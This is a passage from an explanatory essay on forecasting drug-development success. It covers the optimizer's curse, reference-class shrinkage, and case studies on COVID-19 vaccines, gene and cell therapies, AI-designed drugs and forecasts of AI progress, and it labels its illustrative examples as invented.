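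The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-step proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that second estimate is right on average. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one, so on average the company gets no more than it expected, and usually less.

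The problem grows with the number of options. If all the options have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 56% of the typical error (the standard deviation) with two options, 85% with three and 154% with ten. With 30 options, it is about twice the typical error, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), the consultant Gary Summers gives the example of three drug projects, each worth $100 million and estimated with a typical error of $75 million. The highest of the three estimates averages $163 million.

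The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is easier to identify. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) corrects an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values are one typical error apart, the expected disappointment is 54% of that error instead of 22%, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

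The curse is also weaker when the estimates share the same errors. If a company overestimates the price of every drug by the same amount, choosing between them adds no further disappointment. But all the estimates are still too high, which can be a worse problem than the curse.

Forecasters can correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. In simple cases, this is the shrinkage Kahneman and Tversky proposed, which moves each estimate toward the reference class average. Summers estimates that only about a quarter to a third of the variation in profit forecasts made just after phase II reflects real differences between drugs. With r at 0.3 and a class average of $100 million, an estimate of $163 million becomes 100 + 0.3 × 63, or about $119 million.

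Shrinkage can change which drug the company picks if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the class average is $80 million. Drug A has an estimate of $120 million and an r of 0.8, while drug B has an estimate of $150 million and an r of 0.3. The corrected values are $112 million for A and $101 million for B, so the company should choose A.

Summers's simulations suggest that companies overvalue the drugs they take into phase III by 25% to 45%, even if their forecasts are right on average. Those results depend on his assumptions about profits and forecasting errors, so they justify checking a company's own record but not applying a standard discount.

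Ben-Haim points out that the correction needs a prior, and it may be unclear where to get one. A good reference class largely solves this problem for drugs, but not for projects with no close precedent. The best method also depends on the company's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, finds that estimating the value of the chosen option calls for a different correction than limiting the loss from choosing the wrong one.

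The same problem affects probabilities. A company that starts with 100 candidates and keeps the 20 with the highest forecasts will tend to keep those that its experts overrated by chance. If the 20 forecasts add up to more approvals than the company gets, the experts may still have been right on average about all 100. As with phase II results, a forecast that already includes the right prior needs no further correction for this selection.

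### When a low success rate is worth paying for

The decision to continue should depend on expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by what success would be worth, minus the expected cost. An intervention can therefore be worth pursuing even if its corrected forecast is low.

Suppose phase I costs $5 million, phase II $20 million and phase III $150 million. A company pays for each phase only if the drug reaches it. At the 2011–2020 rates, 52% of drugs reach phase II and 15% reach phase III, so the expected cost per drug is 5 + 0.52 × 20 + 0.15 × 150, or about $38 million. With a 7.9% chance of approval, the company breaks even if an approved drug is worth about $480 million. If it is worth $1 billion, the expected profit is about $41 million per drug, even though more than nine out of ten drugs fail.

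Twenty such drugs would have an expected profit of about $820 million, but there would be a 19% chance that none is approved, or 48% if they share a target as in the earlier example. A company that would go bankrupt without an approval may sensibly refuse a portfolio that a larger funder would accept. The company could also share the costs or choose drugs that are less alike.

A portfolio can sometimes remain profitable even if its assumed success rates are slightly too high. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates a $12.5 billion fund for global drug development. The fund's average return to shareholders is 12.0% a year, and cutting the success rate in every phase by a tenth lowers this to 10.3%. An error of that size in the success rates is much smaller than expecting five approvals when historical rates suggest 1.6.

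Vaccines show how large a rare success can be. Young and colleagues report that the March of Dimes, an American charity, spent about $26 million on developing the polio vaccine, and that vaccination has since saved a net $180 billion in treatment costs in the United States alone. On those figures, the spending would have been worthwhile even if the chance of success had been only about 1 in 7,000. But polio is a favourable example, chosen after the vaccine had succeeded, and others also paid for the work. A fair estimate of the return on vaccine research has to include spending on vaccines that failed.

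They also cite an estimate that every dollar spent on HIV vaccine research would return $2 to $67. That estimate assumes a 50% effective vaccine becomes available by 2030, so it leaves out the risk of failure. If the chance of such a vaccine were 40%, the expected return would be roughly $0.80 to $27 per dollar. The research could still be an excellent investment, but at the low end it would lose money on average.

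Expected values become less reliable as the chance of success gets smaller. A $100 million project with a possible payoff of $50 billion breaks even at a 1 in 500 chance of success. Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would therefore lead to opposite decisions, and telling such small chances apart takes thousands of comparable cases. A funder who picks the long shot with the highest expected value out of many is also likely to pick one whose chances someone has greatly overestimated.

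## How historical rates mislead when the case is new

Checking a forecast against historical success rates, whether for one drug or a whole portfolio, assumes that new candidates will succeed and fail for much the same reasons as old ones. That assumption can be badly wrong. In early 2020, a forecaster who relied on the record of past vaccines would have expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take years. Regulators authorised the first ones before the end of that year.

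Historical rates can mislead in four situations:

- The novelty removes a cause of past failures. If a third of earlier drugs failed because they damaged the liver, and a new one never reaches the liver, the old failure rate is too high for it.
- Money, urgency or rules have changed. A project that would once have waited two years for funding may now start at once.
- People choose the candidates differently. A company that starts testing only drugs with genetic support should expect a different success rate from its old one.
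- The outcome lies outside anything on record. If the fastest of 30 projects took four years, their record can't separate a 1% chance of finishing in one year from a 10% chance.

Such changes can also make the old rate too optimistic. Companies that move on to harder diseases may succeed less often than they did before, which is one possible reason industry success rates have gradually fallen.

### The cause-of-failure test

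Every drug in trials is new in some way, so the forecaster has to work out whether the novelty matters. To do this, the forecaster lists the causes of past failures, estimates how many failures each cause accounts for, and says which causes the novelty removes.

Suppose 100 drugs enter phase II and 29 pass. Of the other 71, 40 stop because they don't work well enough, 15 because of side effects and 16 for business reasons. (The 16 is in line with the reported causes of failure, but the split between the 40 and the 15 is invented.) A new design that prevented all the side effects would not save all 15 drugs, because some of them would turn out not to work. If the 15 passed as often as the other 85, the overall pass rate would rise from 29% to 34% (29/85).

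| Failures the novelty removes | Number | New pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29% |
| All side effects | 15 | 34% |
| Half of the weak effects | 20 | 36% |
| All weak effects | 40 | 48% |
| All weak effects and side effects | 55 | 64% |

A team that forecasts a 70% chance of success because of a novelty is claiming that the novelty removes about 59 of the 71 failures, leaving 29 successes out of 41. That is more failures than weak effects and side effects cause together. The 64% in the last row is a little low, because a company would be less likely to drop a drug that clearly worked. Even so, a novelty would have to remove most of the usual failures to justify a 70% forecast.

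The forecaster should also add to the list any new ways the intervention could fail because it is novel. A therapy made from a patient's own cells may avoid some side effects but be much harder to manufacture. Like a reference class, the list is best made before the results are in.

When the forecast is about how long something will take, the list contains causes of delay instead of causes of failure. COVID-19 vaccines show why it helps to keep the two lists separate.

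### COVID-19 vaccines

In late June and early July 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a vaccine would reach the general public in the United States or Canada (*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, 2022). The experts' median answer was September or October 2021. The researchers put the same question that summer to about 2,000 members of the public, whose median answers were August 2021 for Americans and September 2021 for Canadians.

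Vaccines reached the general public in late spring 2021, so all three groups were a few months too pessimistic. Press reports at the time had mentioned early 2021, which was closer.

The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large North American trial would find no benefit, and the public gave 55%. The first large trials found a benefit, which is slight evidence against the public's higher figure.

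In *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, Cabral, Braga and Mota (2021) report similar views from an earlier and larger survey. They asked virus researchers in May 2020 whether a vaccine would be available within 18 months. Of the 1,219 who answered, 63% thought it likely, 24% expected it to take longer and the rest didn't know. Several countries began vaccinating only seven months after the survey.

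These forecasts predicted much faster development than the historical record suggested, though they look cautious now. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of the mRNA vaccines, the mumps vaccine took four years to reach the public, the rotavirus vaccine 15 and the chickenpox vaccine 28. The experts expected COVID-19 vaccines to take less than two years from the discovery of the virus. Their estimate was slightly too long, but moving it towards the historical average would have made it much worse.

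The record of success was a better guide than the record of time. In August 2020, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* warned that most candidates would fail, and quoted general failure rates of 30% in phase I, 69% in phase II, 42% in phase III and 15% at the regulator's review. When Kane and colleagues ran their survey, three candidates were in phase III, eight in phase II and 11 in phase I. At the quoted rates, we would expect the following:

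| Phase | Candidates | Chance of approval for each | Expected approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 3 | 0.58 × 0.85 = 49% | 1.5 |
| II | 8 | 0.31 × 49% = 15% | 1.2 |
| I | 11 | 0.70 × 15% = 11% | 1.2 |
| Total | 22 | | 3.9 |

If the candidates were independent, the chance that all of them would fail was only 1%. The real risk was higher because many of them targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein, and could have failed together. Even so, an ordinary base rate suggested that at least one vaccine would succeed, but not that it would arrive so soon.

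The cause-of-failure test explains the difference. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) describes the changes that developers, funders and regulators made, most of which removed waiting time.

| Usual cause of delay | What changed for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Finding a target on the virus | Work on the related SARS and MERS viruses had already pointed to the spike protein |
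| Inventing a way to make the vaccine | Companies had spent decades on methods such as mRNA that they could adapt to a new virus |
| Finishing one trial phase before starting the next | Developers combined phases or ran them side by side |
| Waiting for enough people in a trial to fall ill | The disease was widespread, so results came quickly |
| Building production after good results | Manufacturing began before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked |
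| Waiting for the regulator | Regulators reviewed data as they arrived and gave emergency authorisation |

Public funding made several of these changes possible. Companies usually wait for good results before they pay for a large trial or a factory, because most candidates fail. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* describes how large public investments covered much of that risk. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence became public on 12 January.

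A forecaster could have seen much of this in June 2020. Three candidates were already in phase III, the two main mRNA developers were using methods they had worked on for years, and companies had announced manufacturing partnerships in March and April. Nobody could have known that the vaccines would work so well, but the forecaster could have ruled out most of the usual delays without knowing that.

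Manufacturing problems still held back some Covid-19 vaccines. Contamination at a factory in Maryland forced Johnson & Johnson to throw away 75 million doses and stopped production there for months. Novavax reported in June 2021 that its vaccine was 90% effective, but the company had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only factory in 2019. It struggled to make the vaccine to a consistent purity at several sites, and the US did not authorise it until July 2022.

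By the end of 2021, 32 COVID-19 vaccines had authorisation from at least one national regulator, but King finds that only five arrived early enough and in large enough numbers to have much effect on deaths worldwide. A forecaster who moved every candidate's date forward by the same amount would have been wrong about most of them.

The same changes would do much less for an HIV vaccine. Reviewing vaccines faster and building factories early can make a working vaccine available sooner, but HIV candidates have failed mainly because they didn't protect people.

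### Gene and cell therapies

Gene therapies add, remove or change genes, and cell therapies put living cells into the patient. Both differ so much from ordinary pills that an industry-wide success rate may not apply to them, but for a long time forecasters had little else to use.

Lee, Seyedmousavi and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France*, which predicted how many of these therapies would reach French patients by 2030. Only 13 had won European approval by the end of 2022, so they used success rates based mainly on conventional small-molecule drugs. Those rates gave a therapy entering phase I a 10.8% chance of approval, and the forecast came to 44 launches.

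Cell and gene therapies now have a longer record of their own, but their success rate depends heavily on which ones we count. *Mapping the clinical development trajectory of cell and gene therapy products* covers 995 products that entered trials between 1993 and 2023. It estimates a 5.3% likelihood of approval, with a 95% range of 4.0% to 6.9%, which is no better than the recent industry rates of 6.7% to 7.9%. By contrast, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene therapies for rare diseases twice as likely to win FDA nod* cites a study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that found that 19% of gene therapy programmes for rare diseases succeed from phase I, compared with 7.3% of all drug programmes.

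Some cancer treatments have also done well. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack the cancer and put them back. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *New analysis by Tufts NEWDIGS* gives this and a closely related treatment a 17% chance of getting from phase I to approval.

| Group | Approved, from phase I | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| All cell and gene therapies | 5.3% | – |
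| Those with orphan designation | 9.4% | 3.2% for those without |
| Gene therapies for rare diseases | 19% | 7.3% for all drugs |
| CAR-T and related therapies | 17% | 5.3% for all cancer drugs |

Regulators give orphan designation to treatments for rare diseases. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, and a therapy that supplies a working copy acts directly on the cause. This removes much of the doubt about whether the developers have chosen the right target, and a wrong target is a common reason for drugs to fail. Developers of a gene therapy for a common disease with many causes can still choose the wrong target, as developers of a pill can. The test therefore suggests a higher success rate for gene therapies in single-gene diseases and no automatic increase for the rest, which fits the figures.

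The size of the advantage is less certain. Comparing gene therapies for rare diseases with all drugs for all diseases mixes up the effect of the therapy with the effect of the disease. Comparing them with ordinary drugs for the same diseases would be fairer. NEWDIGS's *Are Cell and Gene Therapy programs a better bet?* (2023), a brief from a research group at Tufts Medical Center, reports that long-lasting therapies for rare diseases and blood cancers are 2 to 3.5 times as likely to succeed. However, part of that range comes from comparisons with the average drug.

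The figures for CAR-T also include a 100% success rate in phase III, compared with 48% for cancer drugs generally. A perfect record usually means that few programmes have got that far, so nobody should forecast 100% for the next one. Norman also acknowledges in *Clinical development success rates for durable cell and gene therapies* that the *Nature Reviews* study had a grant from the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field and so has a financial interest in the results.

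The low figure of 5.3% may be too low for a therapy that enters trials now, because it uses data going back to 1993 and counts early failures in full. Those failures taught developers which methods to avoid. The FDA approved none of the long-lasting therapies in the *Nature Reviews* study before 2017 and has approved 30 since.

These choices would have greatly changed the French forecast. Lee and colleagues found 327 programmes in phase I. About 35 of them would eventually win approval at a rate of 10.8%, 17 at 5.3%, and 62 at 19%. Since the programmes covered both rare and common diseases, a separate rate for each group would have been better than any of the three, once enough data existed.

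### Drugs designed with AI

Companies now use AI to design drug molecules and, less often, to choose the target. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made an early count of how such drugs had done in trials. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of their review, reports that 75 molecules from companies built around AI had entered trials since 2015. These were the results by December 2023:

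| | Passed | Rate | 95% range | Historical rate they quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 30% to 40% |

Chance could not easily explain the phase I result, but the phase II result is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. According to the summary, these rates, combined with the historical rate for phase III, would roughly double the share of drugs that succeed. At the 2011–2020 rates for the later stages, the likelihood of approval from phase I would be 0.875 × 0.40 × 0.524, or 18%. If one of the four phase II successes had failed, it would have been 14%.

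The latest figures show the same pattern. IQVIA found a 75% phase I success rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, adds that the two groups did about equally well in phase II. Too few programmes had finished phase III to compare. Comparing companies of the same size is fairer than using the whole industry as the baseline, but the number of programmes is still fairly small.

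*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, offers a natural explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so a better molecule can't make a drug effective if its target plays little part in the disease.

Some failures fit this account. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a June 2026 review, reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy in trials. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well. That reason was unrelated to how well Exscientia had designed its own molecule.

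We can roughly estimate this from the list of 71 phase II failures. Suppose better molecules prevent half of the 15 failures from side effects and a quarter of the 40 from weak effects, since some drugs work poorly because too little reaches the right part of the body. That removes about 17 failures and raises the pass rate from 29% to 35%. Detecting a difference that small would take hundreds of finished programmes, so equal results in phase II don't rule out a modest benefit, but they do count against a forecast of 70%.

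The better results in phase I may also have causes other than AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's account supports part of this, since the largest group of AI-enabled programmes designed molecules for known targets. This is a selection problem, because the AI candidates were chosen differently from those behind the historical rate. If drugs for well-known targets are also more likely to succeed in phase II, a phase II result no better than average is slightly disappointing.

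AI could do more to raise phase II success rates if it helped companies choose better targets. The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI helped find the drug's target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity improved in the group on the highest dose and fell in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but this one small trial is a weak basis for a new base rate, especially since it mainly tested safety and lung capacity was a secondary measure.

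The record also lags behind the technology, because a drug that finishes phase II today was designed with tools several years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Newer drugs may do better, but a team that claims this still has to name the failures its newer tools prevent. For now, the forecast for an AI-designed drug entering phase I should be higher than usual for that phase. Once the drug reaches phase II, the ordinary rate for its disease and type of target is the better starting point.

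### Forecasts of AI progress

Outside medicine, a large 2022 tournament measured how well people forecast things that were changing quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests.

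By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI results. Three of these were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025.

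| Result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The four surprises are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same advances in AI caused all of them. But forecasters made the same error in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, the researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

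The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't establish why the superforecasters did worse, but a plausible reason is that they relied on habits that work well elsewhere. On most questions, things change slowly and dramatic events don't happen, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually score well. But AI companies were spending far more each year and changing how they trained their systems, so the past pace of progress reflected budgets and methods that no longer applied.

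New technology does not always move faster than forecasters expect. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Making every technology forecast more optimistic after seeing the AI results would have made these errors worse.

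Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so this doesn't show that either rule would have predicted the AI results. Still, it gives people reason to doubt that they can usually tell when the past is no longer a guide.

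### The dispute over the outside view

People also disagree in principle about how far to trust past cases when something new comes along, and a long argument about this began with forecasts of AI. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog that people writing about a future leap in machine intelligence rely too heavily on the inside view. They imagine in detail how it might happen and forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. He looked instead at earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the start of farming and industry. If another jump were as large, the world economy would double in weeks or months instead of about 15 years.

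Hanson's approach is a useful answer to the claim that a unique case has no base rate. Every case is unique in its details, including Kahneman's textbook and every drug in phase II, but most of the details that set those cases apart made no difference to the result. Hanson's example also shows that an outside view need not be cautious.

Some people support the forecast that AI will bring enormous change by comparing it with past transformations, but that class contains only two or three events over thousands of years. Other people have compared the same forecast with religious and political prophecies of a new world, whose very poor record suggests no such change. This is the reference class problem again, and choosing between the two classes depends on how AI works.

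In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, accepts that the outside view (forecasting from similar past cases) works for something like a student's essay deadline, because the new essay resembles past essays about as closely as they resemble each other. He objects that when a case is much less similar, each side can pick its own class of past cases and declare the discussion over. He would rather they discussed causes.

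Past development times were a poor guide to the COVID-19 vaccines because no earlier vaccine had been developed under similar conditions. The strongest objection to setting historical rates aside is that the person who decides whether a case is different enough usually already believes in the project. Most claims that a case is different enough prove wrong. Nearly every drug that enters phase II is new in some way that its developers think important, yet about 71% do not advance further.

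A forecaster can take a claim of novelty into account and still use the historical rate. Suppose a team says that what is new about its intervention prevents all failures from weak effects, which would raise its chance of passing from 29% to 48%. If such claims hold up one time in ten, the forecast should be 0.1 × 48% + 0.9 × 29%, or about 31%. If evidence about this particular novelty raises the claim's probability to 50%, the forecast rises to about 38%. The one in ten is illustrative, since nobody appears to have counted how often these claims hold up.

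A case can also be new in one respect and ordinary in another. Past vaccines were a poor guide to how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take but a reasonable guide to whether one would succeed. Yudkowsky's rule works better when we apply it to each part of a forecast separately.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects to the term "outside view" itself because people use it for many methods besides reference-class forecasting. These include extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts of building costs doesn't show that any of these other methods work. He recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

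The tournament's two simple rules illustrate his point. People might call either one an outside view, but when a test score has been rising fast, one rule predicts that the rise will stop and the other that it will continue. Someone who says only that "the outside view" favours slow progress hasn't said which rule they used or why.

The broad term has some justification, because each of these methods makes a forecaster look beyond the story of the case at hand. Even a vague reminder to do that can help. Seymour Fox thought of the other curriculum teams only when Kahneman asked. So the question is worth asking, but the answer should still name the method used. A forecaster who reports "29% of 1,000 phase II drugs passed, and this one prevents failures from side effects" gives a critic two claims to check. If no set of past cases is close enough to supply the first number, the forecaster needs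 other methods.

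## Forecasting without a close precedent

When no past cases closely match a new treatment, a forecaster can still use history for parts of the forecast. Each of the five methods below has a serious weakness, so it helps to try them all on the same case and see how far the rough estimates differ.

Suppose a company wants to treat a rare inherited muscle disease by injecting patients with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. Phase I is about to start, and the team gives the treatment a 40% chance of US approval. Companies have tested ten other treatments that move working parts from one cell to another, and regulators approved none of them. The company, the ten failures and the experts who appear later are invented.

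### Splitting the forecast into stages

A new treatment rarely differs from earlier ones at every stage, so the forecaster can use historical rates for stages where the usual causes of failure still apply and use judgement for the rest. Here the main unknown is phase II, which will test whether the injections help patients. If we use the 2011–2020 rates for the other stages, the chance of approval is the chance of passing phase II multiplied by 0.27 (0.520 × 0.578 × 0.906).

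So even if the treatment were certain to pass phase II, the forecast would be only 27%. A team that forecasts 40% is also claiming that the treatment has better odds than usual at other stages, and it needs separate reasons for that.

Some stages that look ordinary may have unusual success rates. *Turning genes into medicines* describes a worldwide shortage of manufacturing capacity and trained staff for gene and cell therapies. CAR-T and similar therapies for blood cancers did worse than the average cancer drug in phase I but better in every later phase, according to NEWDIGS. If the mitochondria had a 40% chance of passing phase I instead of 52%, every estimate based on these stages would fall by about a quarter.

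The evidence on regulatory review is mixed. *Cell and Gene Therapy Will Transform Lives—If We Let It*, an opinion piece in BioSpace, mentions delayed approvals and closer scrutiny of trial data. But Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the FDA rejected none of the cell and gene therapies that reached final submission in the *Nature Reviews* study. The ordinary 90.6% approval rate seems reasonable to use for now.

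The same approach works for time. Lee and colleagues assumed that a cell or gene therapy takes nine years to get from phase I to launch, based on the average trial times of therapies that had won approval. That average excludes therapies that stalled and the time regulators and insurers take to decide, so nine years is optimistic for a new type of treatment.

A simulation can sometimes replace part of the guesswork about the new stage. *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions* (Zhou, Graff and Chen, 2020) describes how GlaxoSmithKline assessed two compounds for a rare brain disease before testing either in people. Each compound had to reduce the activity of an overactive protein in the brain without shutting the protein down in the rest of the body. The researchers simulated 1,000 trials for each compound, varying how overactive the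 protein was and how easily the compound entered the brain.

A simulated trial succeeded if at least 80% of patients got the right balance and fewer than 5% lost too much of the protein's activity outside the brain. At its best dose, one compound succeeded in 61% of simulated trials and the other in 21%. Animal safety tests limited the better compound to about a third of its best dose, which reduced its success rate to just under 1%. If only half the patients had to get the right balance, its success rate at that lower dose was 43%.

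The forecast therefore depended heavily on what counted as success. It also covered only whether the compound would act on the protein as planned, which might not be enough for patients to improve.

### Averaging several imperfect classes

Forecasters who lack a good reference class often use one that matches the new intervention on only one feature. *The estimated annual financial impact of gene therapy in the United States*, for example, takes its success rates from more than 55,000 programmes, matched by disease area but not by type of treatment. Forecasters can also average several classes, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant.

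Three reference classes could apply to the mitochondria. Two of them are all drugs, with a success rate from phase I of 7.9%, and gene therapies for rare diseases, with a rate of 19%. The 19% is not very stable, since an earlier NEWDIGS estimate, using trials up to 2020, was 27.6%. NEWDIGS also warns that its figures may be too high because it didn't follow groups of programmes from start to finish.

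The other class consists of earlier drugs that were also new in kind. *Approval success rates of drug candidates* (Yamaguchi, Kaneko and Narukawa, 2021) followed drugs that entered phase I between 2000 and 2010. Of the 138 gene, cell, nucleic acid and viral therapies, 4.3% were approved, compared with 12.8% of all 3,999 drugs. These rates are per drug and the 7.9% is per drug-disease pair, so we can't compare them directly. But the new types succeeded about a third as often as drugs in general, and applying that ratio to the 7.9% gives about 2.7%.

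| Weighting | All drugs (7.9%) | New types, 2000s (2.7%) | Rare-disease gene therapies (19%) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly new types | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Less weight on gene therapies | 40% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Mostly gene therapies | 20% | 10% | 70% | 15% |

Moving ten points of weight from the 2000s class to the gene therapies raises the forecast by 1.6 percentage points. No set of weights can raise it above 19%, so a higher forecast would require another class or a reason to expect this treatment to do better than all three.

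The weights are opinions, so the forecaster should write them down before calculating the forecast. Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn that newer therapies may do better than those in their data, which is a reason not to put most of the weight on the 2000s.

### When every earlier attempt failed

None of the ten similar treatments was approved, a success rate of 0%. But ten failures don't prove that success is impossible, so 0% is a bad forecast. Two standard rules give more sensible estimates.

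Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the estimated success rate is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 8.3%. The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

The Jeffreys prior adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. It assumes rates near 0% or 100% are more likely than rates in the middle. That makes sense if an approach tends to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. Statisticians also like this prior because the starting assumption stays the same whether they work in probabilities or in odds.

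Both rules start from a 50% chance, which is much too high for an untested drug. An alternative is partial pooling, which here means starting from the 7.9% success rate for all drugs and giving it as much weight as, say, 20 earlier cases.

| Record so far | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Starting from 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 50% | 50% | 7.9% |
| 0 in 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
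| 0 in 50 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

After three failures, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success, more than twice the rate for ordinary drugs. With so few attempts, this estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption. The estimates in the last column at least start from a realistic rate.

Ten failures are only weak evidence that this kind of treatment does worse than ordinary drugs, because ten ordinary drugs would all fail 44% of the time. But a 40% success rate is very unlikely, since it would produce ten straight failures less than 1% of the time. If all ten failed for the same reason, they count as fewer than ten separate attempts, and a treatment that avoids that problem could do much better.

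With more cases, the choice of rule matters less. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of acute-injury treatments first tested in rodents, classified 83 drug therapies that had reached human trials. Three (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the use tested. Laplace's rule would give 4.7% and the Jeffreys prior 4.2%. Including another four that the review called successes "with caveats" would raise the plain rate to 8.4%, so the definition of success matters more here than the rule.

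### The record of earlier novelties

Monoclonal antibodies and gene therapy once had no precedent, and their early decades give some idea of what to expect from a new type of treatment.

Monoclonal antibodies are identical copies of a single immune protein. According to *How mRNA therapeutics are entering the monoclonal antibody field*, researchers developed the method for making them in 1975, and regulators licensed the first one in 1986. The early antibodies came from mice and provoked immune reactions in patients. In the 1990s, researchers learned to replace the mouse parts with human ones. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that approvals of biological medicines, a group that includes antibodies, grew from 1.2 a year in 1980–1992 to 11.5 a year in 2012–2022.

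Gene therapy took longer than predicted. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports that when trials began in the late 1980s, people expected it to treat single-gene diseases in less than a decade. In 1999, an 18-year-old died from an immune reaction to the virus carrying the gene. A few years later, five children treated for a rare immune disorder developed leukaemia, and a sixth case followed 15 years after that. Development almost stopped. The Medicine Maker's *Gene therapy the rocky road to success* dates the first approval in China to 2003 and the FDA's first approval for an inherited disease to 2017. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012.

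Both histories suggest that a new type of treatment may need a redesign before it works well, and that the company that runs the first trials may not benefit. They are less useful for predicting how long this will take. Antibodies took 11 years from invention to first licence. Gene therapy took 44 years to be licensed in Europe, counting from 1968, when researchers first used a virus to transfer a gene, or about 25 years counting from the first trials in patients.

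This class also leaves out new technologies that never produced a medicine, so it gives a reasonable idea of how long delays can be but makes eventual success look much too likely. The 138 therapies that Yamaguchi and colleagues followed are a better guide to success because they include ones that failed.

### Asking experts about the effect

For some very new treatments, such as novel gene therapies, the available success rates may seem irrelevant. Hampson and colleagues suggest that a company could ask experts how large the treatment's effect is likely to be and use their answers without adjusting them to a historical rate. They offer this as an idea for further work and haven't tested it.

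The experts should estimate the effect on patients and leave the chance of approval to a calculation. Suppose the company hopes the mitochondria will let patients walk 30 metres further in six minutes. It plans a phase II trial with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The same trial would have a 29% chance of a statistically significant result if the true improvement were 15 metres, and a 2.5% chance if there were none. Five experts with no stake in the company each divide 100% among the three possibilities before hearing one another's views.

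| | No effect | 15 metres | 30 metres | Chance of passing phase II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical expert | 85% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Average of the five | 60% | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Most hopeful expert | 30% | 35% | 35% | 39% |

These figures fill the gap in the stage-by-stage forecast. Multiplying each by 27% gives a chance of approval of 2%, 6% or 11%.

The highest figure, 11%, is slightly too low because the stages are connected. If the most optimistic expert is right, a treatment that passes phase II probably works, and its chance of passing phase III would be nearer 75% than the usual 58%. That would raise the figure to about 14%. Any forecast that combines a judgement about one stage with average rates for the others can have this problem.

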